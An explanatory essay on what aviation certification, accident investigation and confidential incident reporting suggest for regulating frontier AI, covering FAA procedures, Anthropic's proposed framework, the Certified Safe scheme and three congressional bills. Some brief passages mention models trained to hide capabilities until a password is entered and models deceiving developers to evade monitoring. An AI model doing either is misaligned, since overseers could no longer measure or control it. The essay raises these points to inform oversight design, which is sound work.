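# What aviation safety can and cannot teach the governance of frontier AI

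## How airliners are approved, and what a frontier AI model is

Aviation safety regulation is the set of rules, approvals and investigations that governments use to limit the danger of flying. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year with very few fatal accidents, and people who want rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often cite aviation as the precedent. Some want a regulator to certify each model before release, as aviation regulators certify each aircraft design. Others would adopt only aviation's methods of learning from failure, and sceptics doubt that another industry can copy aviation's success. All these positions depend on how regulators approve aircraft and how companies make and sell AI models.

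### One airliner, from application to grounding

Before a new jet airliner from an American manufacturer may carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases. In the first, which is mostly paperwork, the company presents the aircraft and applies for the type certificate and for separate permission to manufacture. The FAA appoints a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks.

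The FAA and the company then agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from standing airworthiness rules. Under the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the government's online text of the procedure, the design must meet the rules in force on the day of the application. An application for an airliner lasts five years, unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start, and a company that overruns has to accept newer rules. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions meant to provide an equivalent level of safety. It can also accept a design that misses a requirement if something else in the design makes up for it.

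For each requirement, the company drafts a plan to show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA reviews the plan and sets the pass criteria. To show that a wing is strong enough, for instance, a manufacturer may bend a full-size one on the ground until it carries one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

Then the company runs the ground and flight tests, hands over its engineering data and signs a statement that the design complies. The FAA inspects the prototypes, oversees the flight tests and makes its own finding on compliance. Under an arrangement called delegation, the manufacturer's own staff do much of this checking on the FAA's behalf, which drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An airliner also has to fly for at least 150 hours to show that its systems work reliably, or 300 hours if its turbine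 engines are of a type new to certified aircraft. If the company's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the company has corrected the problem. Finally, the FAA must find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe, even if the design meets every listed requirement.

The type certificate covers only the design. The factory needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its quality controls and suppliers. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly. The handbook *Airworthiness* explains this distinction for both European and American rules. The airline needs its own certificate, which covers maintenance, crew training and operating procedures. Its pilots need regular checks, a rating for the aircraft type and an airline licence, which in the United States normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. *Certified Safe*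 (2024), which proposes a system for frontier AI modelled on the FAA's process, calls this kind of regime approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product until a regulator accepts evidence from experiments on the product that it is safe.

A type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. During that time, if the manufacturer determines that a defect in any aircraft in the fleet has caused one of thirteen listed events, such as a fire, an engine failure or a brake failure, it must tell the FAA within 24 hours. A review board at the agency decides whether the condition is unsafe. If it is, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair. Under the procedure in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first. If the danger is imminent, it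 sends an emergency directive straight to the owners, which binds them immediately.

Regulators issued two emergency orders of this kind in November 2025. On 8 November the FAA prohibited all flights by the MD-11, a three-engined jet by then used for freight, until operators had inspected and corrected each aircraft. An engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing had torn away from a UPS freighter during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed at least 14 people, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*. The FAA acted within days, while investigators were still working out how the engine had come off.

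The other order concerned the Airbus A320 family, one of the world's most common airliners. A JetBlue A320 had pitched down in October without a command from its pilots. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported Airbus's warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 jets might need a software fix. Airbus had introduced the weakness in an earlier software update to an onboard computer, as the European regulator EASA explained in 2026 when it replaced its emergency directive with a fuller one.

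The FAA can also reopen many old approvals at once. In 2001, five years after a fuel tank exploded on a TWA Boeing 747, it ordered holders of type certificates issued since 1958 for large turbine-powered airliners to review the fuel tanks for possible ignition sources and to design changes where the tanks fell short.

### Regulator and investigator

The MD-11 case involved two American agencies. The FAA writes the safety rules, approves designs, oversees makers and operators, and can ground aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it makes no rules. The FAA's European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), certifies designs for the EU and issues directives about them, while national bodies investigate accidents. Agreements between governments allow the FAA to certify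 a foreign aircraft based on the home regulator's examination. The FAA therefore relies heavily on EASA when certifying an Airbus, as EASA does on the FAA for a Boeing.

Accident investigation is kept separate from rule-making because an accident may stem from a rule the FAA wrote or an approval it gave, and if the FAA also ran the investigation, it would be judging its own work. Congress gave this reason in 1974 when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congress later addressed a related conflict within the FAA. According to Eli Dourado's essay on the rules for small aircraft, *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, the agency was responsible for both promoting and policing civil aviation until 1996, when Congress removed the promotional role after a handful of airliner crashes.

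### The accident record

The most commonly cited accident figures come from two international bodies. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counts only scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms. It recorded four fatal accidents among some 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from ten accidents and a rate of 0.27 in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one accident killed 260 people. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), also counts some charter and repositioning flights, and it recorded eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven in 2024. With so few accidents, a single year shows little about the trend, and IATA's five-year average is a steadier guide. It was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

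The American record was for a time even better. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, but that figure is out of date. In January 2025, an airliner of the regional carrier PSA collided with an army helicopter near Washington, and all 64 people on the airliner died.

Accident rates also vary widely around the worldwide average. Over the same five years, IATA counted 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights for African airlines' jets and 0.14 for North Asian airlines' jets. Airlines in both regions fly many of the same certified types, so design quality cannot explain much of the gap. Operators, airports and national oversight must matter a good deal as well.

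Dourado describes what the FAA calls a safety continuum, in which the rules loosen by steps. Airliners face the strictest rules, and regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Small certified aeroplanes come next, then light-sport aircraft, which need no type certificate but must follow standards agreed within the industry. Amateur builders of experimental aircraft need not follow any particular design standard, and a person may fly an ultralight, which weighs under 254 pounds, without any training.

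Accident rates are higher where the rules are looser. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a 2024 rate of 0.0 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for scheduled US airlines and 0.721 for general aviation, which covers nearly all civil flying other than airline, commuter and charter services. The FAA (2026) reports a preliminary general-aviation rate of 0.61 for fiscal 2025, the lowest so far. Looser rules are only part of the explanation. Private pilots also have less training and often fly alone, and the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists loss of control in flight as the leading cause of accidents. Light-sport and experimental aircraft make a closer comparison, because similar people fly them for similar purposes. Dourado notes that the fatal accident rate for experimental aircraft is about twice that for light-sport aircraft in most years, though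 the light-sport rate fluctuates because those aircraft fly few hours.

### How companies make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The best-known examples are the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training begins with a vast collection of text, code and images. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragments more probable. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further to make it useful and well behaved, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers and tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems. The largest training runs cost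 about $600,000 in 2017, according to *Certified Safe*, and more than $100 million by 2024.

Developers test a new model to learn what it can do. These tests, called evaluations, range from exam questions to long simulated jobs. Some measure ordinary skills, and others check for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. The developer runs most evaluations itself and may invite outside evaluators or a government institute to run more. A test of ability can quickly become too easy. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, a model trained before 2020 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. By 2024 the best models had reached 90%, level with an estimate for human experts. Because an evaluation measures a model under particular conditions, it can also miss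 abilities that a better prompt or access to other software would bring out.

Developers release models in several ways. Most keep the model on their own computers and let the public use it through an app. Other companies send it requests through a programming interface and pay by use. These companies can add their own instructions and data, connect the model to their own software, and sell the result as a legal assistant or a customer-service agent. The developer sets terms of use but does not design these products and may know little about them. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

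A model that runs on the developer's own computers keeps changing after release. The developer can retrain it, rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, tighten or loosen its filters, or replace it with a successor under the same product name. Users may notice only that the answers are different.

Many lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models identify them with a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which rules apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>, a level no model had reached by mid-2024. Compute thresholds are convenient because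 developers can estimate the computation before training starts. But computation is an indirect measure of capability, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of such thresholds among the main obstacles to its own scheme.

### Where the two differ

The dispute over whether aviation's methods suit AI depends on four contrasts, one of which is how stable the regulated product is. An airliner design can stay in production for decades. Its maker needs approval to change it, and needs a new type certificate if the change is extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation. Frontier AI developers release new models months apart and alter them between releases.

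Failure is also easier to define in aviation. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between when people board and when they have all left. Some harms from AI are just as plain, but many have no agreed definition. People disagree about whether a biased answer is a failure, whether a correct answer that helps a criminal is one, and whether the developer, the company that built the product or the user is at fault.

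Airliners and frontier models also differ in purpose. An airliner carries people and cargo between airports, within the weight, speed and loading limits in its approved flight manual. The same frontier model may write software for one customer and discuss medical symptoms with another, and its developer cannot list in advance all the uses people will find for it.

Lastly, engineers understand how an aircraft works in a way that nobody yet understands a model. The type design consists of drawings, specifications, materials and processes that people chose, and a designer can calculate from them how much load a part will bear. Training sets a model's parameters without anyone choosing them individually. Researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into words, but they cannot fully explain how a frontier model arrives at an answer.

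## The case for certifying frontier models as aircraft are certified

People who want governments to certify frontier models base their case on similarities with airliners. Both are useful machines that could kill many people at once, and their makers know far more about them than customers or governments do. On this view, a company should have to convince a public authority that its model is safe before selling it, and the authority should be able to withdraw the model later.

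Supporters also want the law to come before a disaster, whereas such laws have usually come after one. The introduction to *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on the FAA's process, describes an American drug company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A year later, Congress began requiring companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

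### From the 2023 hearings to Amodei's essay

By the spring of 2023, prominent figures were urging Congress to adopt licensing, which would legally require developers to get government permission before developing or releasing a frontier model. *Certified Safe* collects several of their statements. In April, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime", with guarantees of security before companies deploy their models. After a hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed risk assessments before deployment and licensing of the kind common in "safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". In July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told senators that AI models would soon resemble cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can be lethal if badly designed or misused, and that the models should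 have to pass safety tests before release.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a law based on this idea. Developers would need a licence, and to hold one they would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. An oversight body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of incidents.

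Congress did not pass a licensing law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic change in the political mood, with the federal government coming to oppose states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The remaining agreement centred on a more modest requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework explaining how they handle risks.

Anthropic also settled for weaker rules during those years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 he could foresee serious dangers but not the form they would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary rules, and he thinks a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of the compliance effort into ones that hardly matter. The company therefore supported laws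 in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results.

Amodei now considers disclosure insufficient, mainly because of what a new model could do. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei expects biological dangers to follow, and perhaps dangers from AI systems acting on their own. He therefore returns to the 2023 comparison and writes that AI regulation should follow "agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)", because AI now resembles cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He wants frontier models to be tested and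 audited, and he wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that do not meet high safety standards.

He does not expect the comparison to hold indefinitely. The most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and aviation-style rules would then be too weak. He also does not admire approval agencies in general. In the same essay, he asks drug regulators to move faster, since a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through their process and AI may soon give them many more candidates to review. He justifies treating AI differently by arguing that its dangers are new and appear quickly, whereas drug regulators follow assumptions that better science may make too pessimistic. The distinction is fair, but a new AI regulator could develop the same queues.

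### What Anthropic proposes

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay turns the comparison into a list of legal duties. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the same threshold as the EU's, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue or spending would be exempt. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capability might make more sense.

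Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers:

- help with making biological weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over an AI system;
- automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three.

Anthropic chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly cause it soon. The scheme doesn't cover biased answers or everyday mistakes. A type certificate is broader, since it covers everything in an aircraft's design that affects safety.

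Each developer would publish a safety framework and, every six months, a report on the risks of its models, including any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. It would also publish test results when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had weaker safeguards. It would have 15 days to tell the agency about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report a listed defect.

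At least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company would check the developer's account. It would read the unredacted risk report, work with the most capable models, question the staff, and publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's conclusions. A company might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random when the stakes are high. The framework acknowledges that there is not yet a mature supply of qualified evaluators. Amodei's essay leaves open whether a government agency "similar to the FAA" or private bodies under government inspection should do this work.

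The agency could seek fines from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, failed to publish its safety framework or failed to report an incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. For dangerous models, Anthropic offers lawmakers a set of options. The agency could act if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the company, bar it from deploying further covered models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

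Other options would limit the agency's power. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for each remedy, with provisional measures or a fast-track case if a catastrophe was imminent. They could allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal through an expedited process. These limits address a real risk that an official who can block a product worth billions of dollars will use that power to favour a friend or punish a critic.

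This framework is much weaker than aircraft certification. A developer that had met its publishing and evaluation duties could release a model without approval, and the agency could intervene only after finding a violation. If lawmakers also stopped the agency from relying on its own judgement of the risk, it would lack the FAA's power to refuse a design that meets every listed requirement. In his essay, Amodei asks for regulation modelled on the FAA, but the framework is closer to compulsory auditing with a power to stop sales.

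Even so, Axios reported in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. Anthropic drew the opposite criticism in October, after *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If he is right, the company asked for less in private than it had in public four months earlier.

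### One model through the full procedure

*Certified Safe* follows aviation much more closely. Its regulator is an imaginary Federal AI Administration, and a model must pass a checkpoint at the end of each stage before moving to the next. Most stages have a counterpart in aircraft certification.

| Stage | What lets the developer move on | Nearest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | A report of how much computation training will use | First meetings with the FAA about a new design |
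| Before training | A training authorisation | None, since a company may build a prototype without design approval |
| Training | A certification basis, a certification plan and the finished model | Certification basis and certification plan |
| Compliance | A model deployment card and instructions for continued safety | Type certificate and instructions for continued airworthiness |
| After release | Continued compliance, which the agency inspects | Defect reports, inspections and airworthiness directives |

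Suppose a company plans to offer a model called Kestrel through a public chatbot and a programming interface. It tells the agency that training will take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for certification. The agency could also require certification for a smaller model if its design was unusual. A board of agency officials and independent experts oversees Kestrel's certification, much as the FAA sets up a board for a large new aircraft.

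The company then applies for permission to train. The application describes Kestrel's design, its training data, the schedule for using computing power, the safety precautions during training and the security of the data centres. The company must also forecast Kestrel's abilities at several points during training. It might predict that halfway through training, Kestrel will solve between 40% and 50% of a set of hacking problems. If the board finds the reasoning sound and the precautions adequate, it issues a training authorisation.

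This step has no close equivalent in aviation because a model is much easier to steal than an aircraft. A trained model is essentially a computer file, and a thief who copies it has, in effect, everything the developer paid hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The danger therefore begins before release, so *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency check security before the model exists.

During training, the company tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its forecast. If Kestrel solves 70% of the hacking problems at the halfway point, the company has to revise its later forecasts, and the agency can require stronger security. If Kestrel matched the best existing models after only a third of its training and was likely to improve a good deal more, the board could halt the work. These rules give the company a reason to forecast accurately, since an estimate that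 is too high means paying for unnecessary precautions and one that is too low risks a pause.

While Kestrel trains, the agency and the company write its certification basis. Aviation's requirements are very specific. For example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a height of 400 feet on the take-off path, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Kestrel's requirements would need to be just as testable, for example by setting a maximum rate of biased answers on a named set of questions. Because Kestrel can browse the web by itself, the agency might add a special condition that it obey websites' notices barring automated visitors. Such additions are normal for a new kind of aircraft, and the FAA attached 32 of them to the Airbus A380.

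The company also drafts a certification plan that matches each requirement to the tests meant to show that the model meets it. In aviation, this planning is a separate phase before testing, but here the company does it during the months of training, which saves time.

Next, the company runs the tests, with methods meant to bring out the model's worst behaviour, and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has complete access to Kestrel, including its parameters. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without revealing which ones, and can add its own. Similarly, FAA pilots fly a new aircraft to verify the company's data. If Kestrel gave hackers too much help, the company could offer further evidence or change the model, which would mean repeating a large sample of the tests. It could also ask for narrower approval, perhaps to sell Kestrel only to security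 firms it had vetted.

If Kestrel passes, the board issues a model deployment card, which states where and under what conditions the company may offer the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The instructions for continued safety require the company to retest Kestrel with the latest methods and to report harmful incidents. Researchers cited in *Certified Safe* would also require it to report near misses. Inspectors can visit the company and its data centres, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval.

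The scheme regulates changes after release more loosely than aviation does. Kestrel's developer would only have to notify the agency, not obtain its approval, before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, and Kestrel would normally stay on sale while the company repeated some of the tests. A stricter rule could leave a known flaw in place for weeks, but under this one the public may use a version nobody has fully checked.

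The scheme also copies only part of aviation's system. It regulates the model and the data centres that run it, but not the products that other companies build with it. If another company connected Kestrel to hospital records or a bank's payment system, the procedure would require no equivalent of an airline's certificate or a pilot's licence.

### Reasons it should fit, and five difficulties

*Certified Safe* gives several reasons for expecting certification to work. Frontier developers all follow roughly the same sequence of design, training, testing and release, so a regulator can place checkpoints between these stages. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, so a small agency could examine each one closely. Requiring approval also forces companies to share safety information, because a developer that reveals nothing cannot sell its product. Since models can show new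 behaviour after release, the agency would need the power to recall them, which would effectively give it control over releases anyway.

A further reason comes from research on drug approval. A company that depends on a steady flow of new products has to keep its regulator's trust, since cheating on one application could delay the next. Frontier developers depend on new models because competitors overtake their existing ones within a year or so. Aircraft manufacturers seek approval for entirely new designs far less often, and *Certified Safe* suggests this may help explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA about the 737 MAX. If so, the threat of refusal could be a stronger deterrent in AI than in aviation.

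The evidence from aviation is less conclusive. *Certified Safe* cites the very low number of deaths on American airlines as proof that the FAA's process works. But the regional differences in accident rates suggest that this record also depends on much besides design approval. The record supports the claim that approval can be part of a very safe system, but it does not show how much safety approval would produce by itself.

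The proposal also grades a dozen obstacles by how much they threaten it, and five of them fall into the most serious category.

**Secret or substituted models.** A company could have one model certified and then sell another, or secretly use an uncertified model internally. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to appear less capable until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The deception ended after an employee told regulators the truth, and *Certified Safe* therefore recommends strong protection for whistleblowers.

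The certification basis, the list of requirements a model must meet, works only if a model that meets all of them is safe enough to release. The FAA can draw on decades of accidents when it decides what to require. An AI regulator could not, so it might overlook a danger nobody had met before, or two dangers that become serious only in combination.

Even with a good list of requirements, certifiers would need trustworthy tests of whether a model meets them, and the science of testing AI models was young in 2024. The most disputed question about certification is how far developers can demonstrate a model's safety before release.

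**The falling cost of computation.** In 2024, training a model with the capabilities expected at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold cost over $150 million. Because chips and algorithms are improving quickly, *Certified Safe* projects that the same capabilities will cost about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models that need less computation, while cheaper chips would bring many more developers above it. The agency would have reason to lower the threshold to catch those models and to raise it to keep its workload manageable.

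The United States could lose its advantage over China if certification is slow, because no developer's lead lasts longer than about a year. The proposed remedies are to start planning early, let the company submit each piece of evidence as soon as it is ready, and limit certification to a few models. These would help, but they depend on few applications. The 2024 estimate was that each developer released a new generation every one to two years, but frontier developers now release models months apart.

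Because of these difficulties, *Certified Safe* recommends that governments and companies prepare for certification by improving their tests, beginning to work out what would make a model ready for release, and getting better at tracking large uses of computation. It argues that certification is unlikely to be effective without this work.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model.

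The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to aircraft certification. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice began with an executive order of June 2026, which provides for federal vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to The Journal (2026), the order describes developers' participation as voluntary.

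The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it has nothing like a certification basis, but it lets the government block a dangerous model. It resembles aviation regulation mostly in its oversight of the manufacturer. As first introduced, the bill required independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

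Some supporters regard the lack of detailed standards as a strength. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI. In an endorsement on Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should not try to write perfect rules and freeze them. He would rely on "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for what happens in the real world. These verifiers would have far more say in what counts as safe than the manufacturers' staff who check designs for the FAA, because those staff apply the government's standards.

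The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would bring the government closest to developers' daily work by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, somewhat as FAA staff oversee a manufacturer's flight tests. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither measure has a counterpart in aircraft certification. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would let the government block dangerous models without generally requiring developers to obtain approval first. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

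None of the three is law. The FRONTIER Act has been before the House the longest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a much longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The MONITOR Act is days old. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It grew out of an outline that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

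## The case for borrowing aviation's reporting and investigation rather than its certificates

A certificate protects passengers only from dangers that somebody thought to check for. The software weakness behind the A320 emergency of November 2025 was present in approved aircraft and came to light after one of them pitched down in flight. People who hold the second view of aviation's lesson regard such cases as typical. They argue that flying became safe mainly because airlines, manufacturers and governments learned from what went wrong in service, and that the AI industry should copy that learning first. The sociologist John Downer also stresses learning in service, but draws a more sceptical conclusion from it.

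James Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, compares today's AI industry to aviation's early and dangerous decades. Some 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents, and many safeguards were responses to particular kinds of crash. The industry fitted landing gear alarms, for example, because pilots sometimes forgot to lower the gear. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how the industry then moved from studying accidents to finding their warning signs. Rowan Powel, head of safety data management at the European regulator EASA, calls the reporting of mishaps "enormously effective" in the slides of *AI for Safety Data Management*, and says it is part of the reason deaths have fallen since the 1970s. Better engines, navigation and training also helped.

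Governments could introduce incident reporting and investigation for AI before anyone agrees on what a safe model is, and without delaying releases. But companies and their staff would have to disclose their failures, which they have good reasons to avoid. Each of aviation's institutions deals with a different one of those reasons.

### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

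The FAA decided to collect such stories from the whole industry. It realised that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it pays NASA, which cannot punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who has seen or made a mistake describes it on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. A NASA analyst reads the report and can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. Most of the analysts are retired controllers, retired mechanics, or active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

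The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
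- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The system therefore protects people who report honest mistakes that ended safely, which nobody would otherwise hear about.

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule that bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them, and NASA's earlier defence of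 the system, *ASRS*, warns against treating them as a representative sample.

Collecting warnings also achieves little if nobody acts on them. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes in the area over about three years.

In 2023 Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for AI, like aviation's. Developers and the companies that use their models would report near misses and explain how they prevented something worse. Existing lists of AI incidents rely mostly on press coverage, so they record harm that has already happened.

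In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft of such a system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model. Companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, SAFE would notify the organisations affected, and analysts would look for recurring failures and publish tests or detection rules that others could use. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance includes more than 120 organisations and that participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps by AI agents and keep detailed records of them.

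Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, once clipped restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of his instructions. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he writes that he reported himself to NASA because it was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial stake. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA and would be built around its participating companies, with governments as observers. Accascina wants SAFE's lessons to be public by default, as NASA's are, while individual reports stay confidential.

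Justin Flores, a reader of his article, raised a harder problem. Air traffic controllers can see a pilot stray off course, so the pilot gains something by reporting first. An AI company may be the only one that knows its model misbehaved, and if it expects nobody to find out, a promise of leniency gives it little reason to report.

Outsiders can fill some of that gap. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes giving independent researchers legal protection when they look for flaws in good faith, and setting up a centre that passes each flaw to every developer it affects. At present a researcher may tell only one company about a weakness that its competitors share, or keep quiet for fear of legal trouble.

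### Investigations that do not assign liability

Confidential reporting systems exclude accidents, which go to investigators such as the NTSB. Under Annex 13, the international rules for accident investigation, investigators aim to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law supports this by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Bereaved families can still sue, but they must rely on other evidence.

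Accident investigators need help from the people most likely to be at fault. The NTSB normally invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to contribute technical staff, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The board alone decides the probable cause. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. Someone investigating an AI incident would rely on the developer even more, because few outsiders know how a particular model was trained or have the logs of what it did.

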